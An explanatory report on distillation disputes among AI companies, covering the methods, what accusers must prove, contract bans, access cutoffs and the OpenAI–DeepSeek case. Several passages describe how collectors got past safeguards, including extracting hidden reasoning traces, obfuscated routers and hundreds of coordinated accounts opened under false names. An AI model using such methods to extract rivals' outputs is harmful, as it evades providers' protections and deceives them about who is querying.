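# Distillation disputes between AI companies and what they show about detecting hidden model training

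## What distillation is and what an accuser has to prove

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers send prompts to a capable "teacher" model, save its replies, and train a "student" model to reply in the same way. The modern form dates to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Companies have valued it mostly because a small student can keep much of a large teacher's ability and costs far less to run.

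In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies, and in September 2026 three US security agencies published accusations of their own. The Chinese government rejects them. Such accusations are hard to prove, mostly because the training takes place on the accused company's own computers.

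### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text and picks among the likely ones. Developers who own the teacher model can read those probabilities and train the student model to match them, which is called white-box distillation. A rival can't do this, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and customers get text back. Distillation from text alone is called black-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method as supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with good replies.

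Suppose the developers have saved *N* prompts *x* with the teacher's replies *y*. They adjust the student's parameters θ to make the following sum as small as they can:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i), for i = 1 to N

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, so lowering L makes the student more likely to give the teacher's replies. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote *y*, so the same code would also train the student on replies written by hired experts.

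In the simplest form of distillation, a developer trains the student model on the teacher's answers. For example, the developer asks the teacher for a function that finds duplicate entries in a customer list, then trains the student on the request and the function. Chinese researchers have done this openly. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, described one such project from a November 2024 paper. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

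Developers can also train a student on another model's written reasoning. For example, a reasoning model asked how many weekdays fall between two dates first writes out its count, week by week, and then the total. A student trained on this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can learn the procedure, whereas the total alone would teach it very little. Providers know this and often hide the trace or show only a summary, so collecting traces from a rival's model usually means getting past a safeguard. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek of having Claude write out step-by-step reasoning in bulk for use as training data.

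In a third form of distillation, the teacher grades the student's answers. For example, the student writes four replies to a customer's complaint, the teacher scores each against a checklist, and the training makes replies like the best-scoring one more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude this way too. The teacher may return only a number, so a student that learned mainly from scores would presumably pick up less of the teacher's wording, which would make the practice harder to detect in the finished model.

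Some of the traffic accusers count doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes a large volume of traffic over ten days in June to Zhipu, a Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai, and adds that most of it was used to clean material the company had already gathered. The number of exchanges (an exchange is one request and its reply) is therefore a poor guide to how much text any student model learned from.

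### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody in these disputes objects to distillation itself. Anthropic acknowledged in its February statement that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the technique legitimate and useful in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it neutral and common the next day, as Chen and Li reported for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

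The disputes are over permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic deny to competitors in their contract terms, but the two companies define the violation differently. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for secret copying on an industrial scale, in which someone extracts a model's abilities and builds them into another model without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train another. The Shanghai project falls outside Anthropic's definition because it was small and described in a published paper. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition would depend on what the company's terms allowed academics to do.

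Whether the accusers also took other people's work has no bearing on whether a particular company trained a particular model on Claude's replies, though the accused may well have a fair point about hypocrisy when they raise it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* sets the complaints beside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and the copyright suits against OpenAI. The Chinese commerce ministry went further, claiming that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

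### The four links of proof

To say that company B distilled company A's model is to make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What the accuser has to show | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Somebody collected the model's outputs in bulk | Logs of requests and replies | The provider, meaning the company that runs the model and sells access |
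| Identity | A named company did it | Account data, such as payments, network addresses and details that travel with each request | The provider, sometimes with help from cloud companies |
| Use | The company trained a model on those outputs | Training files and staff testimony; failing those, traces in the finished model | The accused, though outsiders can test a released model |
| Effect | The model gained ability from them | Gains on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), ideally against a copy that never saw the outputs | Anyone can run the tests; only the accused could have the copy |

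A hypothetical case shows how much a provider can establish. Alder, a provider, finds that 400 accounts have sent its model 2 million programming requests in five weeks. That is about 143 a day from each account, no more than a busy programmer might send. Alder sees a few templates repeating with small changes, day and night, only when it looks at the accounts together. That establishes the querying. The accounts also share payment cards, and several belong to employees of a rival, Birch.

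Birch admits that the accounts are its own. It says it was building a coding model and wanted to know how far behind Alder it was, so its engineers gave both models a very large set of test questions, compared the results and deleted the replies. Three months later, Birch releases a model that is much better at programming than its last one.

Alder may doubt this explanation, but its logs end where the replies leave its servers, and a reply that Birch saved for a comparison looks exactly like one that it saved for training. An improvement in Birch's model is consistent with either use. If the model sometimes introduces itself as Alder's assistant, that is some evidence of training on the replies, but the web is full of text written by Alder's model, and Birch could have collected some by accident, which is known as contamination. Birch's training files would settle the matter, and so might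 an engineer willing to talk or a hidden pattern that Alder had planted in its replies beforehand. Without any of these, Alder has proved that the queries were made and that Birch made them, but not that Birch trained on the replies. Two million questions is far more than a comparison needs, so a sensible observer would conclude that Birch is probably lying. That is enough to justify closing the accounts, but it may not be enough for a government to impose sanctions.

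### Where the links come apart in practice

Real accusations have the same gaps as the invented case, and a few more. A company can query a rival's model heavily for reasons other than training. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had been passing its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's replies as Kimi's. If so, the traffic was partly for serving customers, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot kept at least some of it. A company can also train on a rival's outputs without querying the model itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Claude's logs would then contain ordinary questions from ordinary users.

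An accuser may be able to identify only some of the people behind a campaign. OpenAI attributed the core of a July 2026 campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all of it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes the company's description of the attempts as "not necessarily successful". OpenAI's account, if accurate, shows that people associated with a named company queried its models. OpenAI called the activity consistent with distillation, which is a much weaker claim than that a student model was trained on the results.

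The public evidence is weakest on use, meaning whether the accused company trained on the outputs it collected. Anthropic states flatly that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on transcripts of Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't explain how it knows what happened to them after they left its servers. A provider could know if, for example, the accused company used the provider's own model to build its training system, since the provider could then see activity that its logs normally miss. Anthropic claims that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs. It does not claim that this happened with Qwen's training, though it does report that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its infrastructure for building models.

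The security agencies are just as definite, but one of their lists is hard to accept. NSA, CISA and FBI name GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Yet the agencies date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later revisions of the DeepSeek models, but the list as written cannot apply to the R1 that caused the original dispute.

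The dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026, shows several of these difficulties. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote on 22 July that the US had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted, but the public could examine K3 itself. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude had spread online, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had found the same thing in a significant share of its replies. These replies are some evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude, but they don't show which Claude model the text came from or whether Moonshot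 collected it deliberately.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, since a company might train on Claude's replies and still owe most of its progress to something else.

A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but that doesn't establish how much Qwen or Kimi gained.

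The most telling test for distillation may be to cut off access to a model's outputs and see whose model development suffers. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November 2026 release partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one anonymous source in a Reuters report that appeared as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, it is evidence both that Zhipu trained on the outputs and that they helped, because losing access would be unlikely to delay a company that had not been training on them. However, the claim rests on one person's account, and the test will be harder to interpret from now on because a US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts the overseas computing power that Chinese companies use for training.

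### Why it matters beyond commerce

Governments may one day sign an agreement that leaves people free to use AI models but limits the training of new ones. Enforcing it would require telling the two apart from outside, which is hard because generating training data looks very much like ordinary use. In February Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported conclusions, and any office worker might send it. Anthropic says the purpose becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a single exchange proves very little. Chinese developers are apparently unsure of the boundary too, as The Straits Times reports that some have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection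 for training begins.

### The main episodes, 2024 to 2026

- Late 2024: Microsoft observes people it suspects of links to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's API, as Just Security recounts.
- January 2025: OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models.
- 12 February 2026: OpenAI repeats the charge in a letter to a US House committee, and Google reports a campaign against its Gemini models.
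- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.
- April 2026: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start sharing data on distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- April 2026: Kratsios accuses China of industrial-scale distillation in a White House memorandum, which ASIS International reports.
- July 2026: US Commerce Department officials raise the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu.
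- 22 July 2026: Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.
- 23 July 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that sanctions will be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.
- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI name six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.
- 9 September 2026: China's commerce ministry calls the allegations groundless and threatens countermeasures.
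- September 2026: Anthropic reports campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and calls Alibaba's the largest it has measured.
- 30 September 2026: OpenAI discloses the July campaign and links its core to people associated with Moonshot.
- 17 November 2026: Reuters publishes a review of more than 300 Chinese documents and finds that distillation has spread from research into industry.
- 26 November 2026: Reuters reports that safeguards against distillation have helped to delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

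## Contract bans on training rivals and the access cutoffs of 2025 and 2026

A provider's first defence against distillation is the contract that each customer accepts before using the model. Ownership of the text gives it little help, because the providers give that away. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* the customer owns Claude's replies, and OpenAI gives its business customers the same right. In return, customers promise not to use the replies, or the service, to build certain rival products. (Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set their conditions through licences instead.)

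### What the four companies forbid

The table compares business terms. OpenAI's wording comes from the May 2025 version of its services agreement, and Google's from its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The fourth document, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), covers Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI developed before taking the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

| Company | What a customer may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
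|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services | Models that sort or classify data, if the customer keeps them in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Google | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | None |
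| SpaceXSI | "use any Output to train" any AI system | Whatever the customer's order form allows |

SpaceXSI has the broadest ban on training. A hospital that used Grok's replies to train a program for sorting its incoming mail would break the ban, even though hospitals don't compete with Grok. OpenAI would allow the hospital to train the same program on its models' replies, as long as the hospital didn't distribute it.

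Anthropic's ban is narrower in that a mail sorter isn't a rival to Claude, but it also covers building a competing product by any means. An engineer at a rival company who has Claude write ordinary software for a chatbot may be in breach even if none of Claude's text is used for training. OpenAI's clause covers only the development of competing models, so the same engineer would have a better defence if they used ChatGPT for, say, the chatbot's billing page.

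Google's terms have banned using the Gemini API to develop competing models since at least 2024, when the ban appeared in the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, still listed the ban in its *Gemini API Terms of Service* entry in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* entry, Google's general terms are broader and bar people from using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine-learning model. Google doesn't define precisely which content it means.

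None of the four clauses mentions benchmarking a rival's model, which most people would not call developing a model. But a developer who learns from the scores that its own model is weak at geometry will probably fix that, and a strict lawyer could say the rival's outputs helped develop the model. Safety testing may also breach a company's terms. ConductAtlas notes that Google bans attempts to get around its models' safeguards outside authorised safety and bug-testing programmes, so testers need Google's agreement first. In practice, companies tolerate a good deal of benchmarking and safety testing, and the 2025 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI was partly about how much to allow.

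### Holding a false customer to a contract

Giving OpenAI a false name is itself a breach, because the company requires accurate account details from businesses and, under its *Terms of Use* (2026), from individuals too. A false name is much easier to show than the training of a rival model, and it is enough to close the account. Anthropic can also ask customers to verify who they are and what they use Claude for, and it can suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaking the rules.

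A contract ban works much less well as a way to win money or a judgment. The person who clicked "agree" is bound, but the provider has to find that person and show that they were acting for a company. Anthropic would then have to take the company to arbitration in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. An award against a Chinese company would have some value, because China has joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But to win one, the provider would also have to prove how the company used the service.

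A provider that sues may also recover little money. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the previous twelve months' fees, with no exception for a customer who trains a rival. If a customer paid $2 million in fees over a year and used the replies to build a model that took $100 million of Anthropic's business, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million unless a court refused to apply the cap, although it could also ask the court to order the customer to stop. OpenAI's terms let it claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions, and they remove the cap for wilful misconduct.

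A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that a user owns the outputs, may publish them under a permissive licence, and so may pass them to people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's business agreement partly supports this argument. It defines "Output" as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input, so a company that trained on a stranger's saved conversations would arguably not be using "Output".

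Anthropic claims that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. If so, the contract ban binds the account holders more clearly than it binds SenseTime. Anthropic also claims that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software. If that is true, whoever held the accounts used for that work breached the contract, regardless of what happened to the transcripts.

Contracts also affect what evidence AI companies keep. SpaceXSI deletes business customers' exchanges within 30 days by default, with exceptions such as suspected violations. Customers can choose a setting under which it keeps no content after sending the reply, even for safety purposes. If a customer distilled Grok under that setting, SpaceXSI would have account and billing records but could not read the past requests. OpenAI reserves the right to keep exchanges that break its restrictions, even after an agreement ends.

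SpaceXSI also requires both sides to cooperate in investigating a suspected breach, including by handing over relevant logs and records. This right is unusual because it covers the customer's own files, which hold the evidence of use. It doesn't help against a customer whose real name the company doesn't know.

### The cutoffs, in order

Between June 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew or restricted access for several customers whose names they knew perfectly well.

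In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, who said the company had wanted to pay for all of it. Windsurf made a programming tool that ran on several companies' models, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it for roughly $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

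Windsurf's access to Claude seems to have depended on who was going to own the company. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of training on Claude's replies, and Windsurf regained access after OpenAI's purchase fell through in July and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company.

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told the magazine that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding and writing, and to see how Claude handled dangerous requests.

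Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems" and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Nulty said that Anthropic would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The two companies agreed that testing was legitimate but disagreed about whether OpenAI had only been testing. Anthropic didn't need to show distillation to claim a breach, because its terms also ban using Claude to help build a competing product. It published no evidence that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's replies, and Nulty didn't allege this in the statement.

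Anthropic already refused to sell in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. It gave distillation as one of its reasons, along with the legal power of some governments to demand data from companies under their control.

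Enforcing this rule requires no evidence of what a customer did with its access. A subsidiary in Singapore that used Claude only to answer customers' emails lost access along with any that were collecting training data. An annual report or company register will usually show whether the rule applies, if the subsidiary signed up under its own name. Some subsidiaries that lost access presumably tried to regain it under another name.

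xAI lost its access to Claude in January 2026. In June, WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) reported allegations that the company had used Claude's outputs to train its coding models for months before the cutoff and had continued afterward, possibly through personal accounts and a coding-assistant service called Blackbox AI. At least some of the traffic may have an innocent explanation. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that some xAI staff had been using Claude for their own programming because they preferred it to Grok.

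**Cursor, August 2026.** Cursor makes another programming tool that relies on other companies' models. After SpaceX, by then the parent of xAI, bought the company, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed 12 November as the date. The announcement's title, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, strongly suggests that the acquisition prompted the decision. Cursor got about eleven weeks' notice, compared with less than five days for Windsurf.

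### Identity without purpose, and purpose without identity

These cutoffs are very weak evidence of any provider's ability to detect hidden training. To cut off Windsurf and Cursor, the provider needed to know only who was buying each company. To apply the ownership rule, it needed to know who held shares in the customer. The OpenAI cutoff was the only one publicly based on how a customer had used the model, and that traffic came from a known company, which acknowledged that it had been evaluating Claude.

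Anthropic's current standard terms let either side end the contract for any reason, with 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends it, though large customers may negotiate their own terms. A cutoff therefore doesn't establish that the customer distilled the model, because the provider may simply not have wanted to supply a competitor.

When the provider knows the customer, as with OpenAI, it can ask what the traffic is for. The customer can say "benchmarking", which may be true. The dispute is then about purpose, and the provider's logs rarely settle it, for the same reason that Alder's logs didn't settle the case against Birch. In the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, the pattern of the traffic reveals its purpose, but the provider doesn't know who is running the accounts, and the company it eventually names can deny any connection.

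Until January, Anthropic could see xAI's requests under xAI's name. If the allegations about xAI are true, the same people then sent similar requests from accounts that looked like any other programmer's. A cutoff makes a rival's work slower and more expensive, which may be reason enough for it, but the provider also loses its best view of what that rival is doing. A provider more interested in gathering evidence than in denying access might do better to leave the account open for a while and monitor it.

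### What Musk said under oath

The clearest public evidence that a named American company trained on a rival's outputs came from Elon Musk's testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found. In a federal court in California, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally did this sort of thing, and said "Partly" when asked whether that meant yes.

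This is evidence of use, which is the hardest part for accusers to prove. Musk had no obvious motive to invent it, since it was awkward for him and helped the company he was suing. But a single word doesn't establish which Grok models were involved, how many replies xAI used, or whether Grok improved as a result. It also doesn't support the separate allegation about Claude.

The testimony was also a by-product of a lawsuit Musk had brought about something else, in which he had to answer questions under oath. A provider can't count on getting such testimony from a rival in another country. Moonshot's executives, for example, have no reason to testify voluntarily in California.

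### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the accusers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of writing without the writers' permission, and defended this by arguing that learning from a text is different from copying it. A distiller can make the same argument, and can add that the provider expressly gave its customers ownership of the replies, whereas novelists never gave OpenAI ownership of their books.

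Providers usually answer that their customers agreed to a contract and the novelists' readers did not. This argument has some merit, since breaking a promise is wrong no matter who owns the text. But many websites also have terms of use. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, which Anthropic disputes. A company that takes its own terms seriously should explain why it gives less weight to other people's.

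A second answer is that distillers use the outputs to build a direct substitute for the product they came from. US courts give weight to this kind of competition. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But many illustrators and journalists say chatbots compete with them in the same way, so they can use this argument against AI companies too.

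The distillation disputes resemble Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement more closely than either side tends to admit. In June 2025 the judge in that case held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled over the pirated copies. On that reasoning, what matters is how a company got the material, so it would be wrong both to pirate books, as Anthropic did, and to open hundreds of accounts under false names to collect Claude's replies.

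Anthropic also argues that distilled models can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards of the original, a concern that doesn't depend on property. The concern is serious, but it applies equally to a capable open-weight model trained honestly, so it has more to do with releasing powerful models than with distillation.

The objection seems right about the moral complaint. Companies that took what they could from the web have little standing to call distillation theft, and governments should be wary of giving them a protection that writers don't have. The objection is much weaker against a provider's right to choose its customers, and most of the cutoffs relied only on that right. xAI is the clearest example of the pattern. On 12 May, within weeks of Musk's testimony, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) barred business customers from distilling the behaviour of its models.

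Musk's defence is that everybody does it. If distilling rivals' models is common among AI companies, an accusation against any one of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, is more likely to be true.

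## OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek came before the other disputes and is one of the few in which the accused company has answered experts' questions in print. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier and had hidden its reasoning traces, partly to keep a competitive advantage.

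### What Microsoft reportedly saw

The first account of the evidence appeared just over a week after R1's release. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed individuals extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, and believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, so its staff were well placed to notice.

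Microsoft told OpenAI what it had seen, and the people involved may have found a way around OpenAI's limits on how much data they could take, according to Silicon UK's summary of the report. The Decoder reports that the two companies blocked the accounts after investigating them. Neither company has published the number of accounts, the amount of data or the reason for suspecting DeepSeek.

The timing fits the accusation, since data taken in autumn 2024 could have gone into R1 or the last stages of V3's training. The same timing would also fit a company measuring a rival's new model shortly before releasing its own, which was Birch's excuse in the invented case.

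OpenAI's statements in January 2025 were cautious. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, but declined to describe the evidence. It told other reporters that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". TRT World's *Microsoft probes if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data* reported a broader claim, that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to replicate the leading American models. That is probably true, but it has little bearing on how DeepSeek made R1.

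David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was much less cautious. Taipei Times (2026) reported a year later that he had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He didn't describe the evidence either.

### What OpenAI told Congress in 2025

The accusation became more specific in April 2025, when the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee quoted a statement in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, which it noted can be used for distillation. OpenAI also said the employees had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

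In its claim about reasoning, OpenAI alleges only that somebody used queries to take material that a developer could train on. Its claim about grading goes further, because grading answers and cleaning data are steps in building a model. OpenAI could plausibly have seen those steps in its logs. For example, a request might contain a mathematics problem, two attempted solutions and an instruction to pick the better one. If thousands of requests arrive with the same instruction, the provider can fairly conclude that the customer is comparing the answers of some model.

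It's harder to tell why the customer is comparing them. Developers routinely have a strong model grade the answers in public benchmarks. In the first version of its R1 paper, published in January 2025, DeepSeek reported that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, had judged R1's answers on two such tests. Some of the grading OpenAI saw may therefore have been testing that DeepSeek had already disclosed. Testing wouldn't explain the filtering and transforming of training data, which is the most damaging part of OpenAI's statement. But OpenAI didn't publish any of the requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the traffic was for filtering and transforming data.

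The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, repeated this conclusion to the same committee. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), added that independent reporting had corroborated it, but the two articles it cites both trace back to DeepSeek's accusers. One reports that OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek, and the other reports Sacks's remarks.

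The accusation also grew firmer as people repeated it. Bloomberg's sources had said only that Microsoft's researchers believed some individuals might be linked to DeepSeek. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says Microsoft and OpenAI both "claimed" in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

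### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with the reviewers' questions and the team's replies. The paper's main claim is that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples. If that is true, DeepSeek had much less reason to copy o1.

DeepSeek's team started with V3-Base, a version of V3 that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. If the model solved a problem in three of sixteen attempts, for example, training made the reasoning in those three more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. Over many problems, the model learned to write long solutions and check its own work. The team called the result R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics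 competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. According to DeepSeek, no outside model wrote any of the reasoning that R1-Zero learned from in this stage.

R1-Zero would have made a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. The team therefore built R1 in a longer process that began with training V3-Base on a few thousand examples of clearly written reasoning. If DeepSeek deliberately used OpenAI's text anywhere, these examples are one of the most likely places. The January 2025 version of the paper was vague about their source. It listed "directly prompting models" for detailed answers among the methods the team had tried, but didn't name the models.

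The later version is more precise. R1-Zero produced the reasoning, human annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. For open-ended questions, whose answers a computer can't check, the team wrote that DeepSeek's own V3 had compared the answers used to train the grader. OpenAI, by contrast, had claimed that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading.

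Mahmood reads the paper as describing the use of "external data" to improve R1. He estimates that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. That number matches the paper, but DeepSeek does not say there that the samples came from OpenAI. Mahmood also argues that the distillation was so extensive that V3 often calls itself ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate. A few thousand samples made for R1 would hardly explain the behaviour of V3, an earlier model. Text that DeepSeek collected from the web is a more likely cause.

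*Nature*'s reviewers asked DeepSeek directly about OpenAI. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers from those models, so V3-Base might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly, but denied including such text on purpose. This contamination argument is reasonable, because by 2024 people had posted enormous amounts of ChatGPT's writing online.

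The team added that V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so V3-Base could not have absorbed o1's reasoning from the web. They also repeated the reinforcement learning on a small model that Alibaba had released in June 2024, and it too became better at mathematics. Both points are good evidence that the method works without help from o1. They are less useful against the original suspicion, because Microsoft reportedly saw the data leave in autumn 2024. Anything collected then would have arrived too late for V3-Base and would have gone into the later stages of training, which the cutoff date does not cover.

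One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told *Nature*'s news reporters that he found the rebuttal as convincing as anything a publication could offer. He couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that the recipe was good enough without them. His opinion deserves some weight because he knows the methods well and is not one of the accusers. But a successful reproduction shows only that DeepSeek could have managed without OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the reviewers had to rely on its description of the data.

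DeepSeek's denial also doesn't cover every way it could have used OpenAI's models. The company denied copying reasoning examples and deliberately putting OpenAI's text into V3-Base. Both denials could be true even if DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to filter out bad training questions, for example. DeepSeek's description of its methods has no obvious place for such a step, but methods sections rarely list every tool engineers used.

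### The memo of 12 February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject in a letter to the select committee titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Arámburo, quotes the letter's two central sentences on DeepSeek. OpenAI claims to have observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers", which are intermediaries that pass requests along and hide where they came from. It also claims to "know" that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation "in programmatic ways".

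OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said that distillation, mostly from China and occasionally from Russia, had continued despite its efforts to remove the people responsible, according to the Taipei Times. Mahmood, who quotes the memo, reports that OpenAI had seen suspicious behaviour from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories. OpenAI said distillers no longer just collected answers but also used its models to filter data and do the work of human graders.

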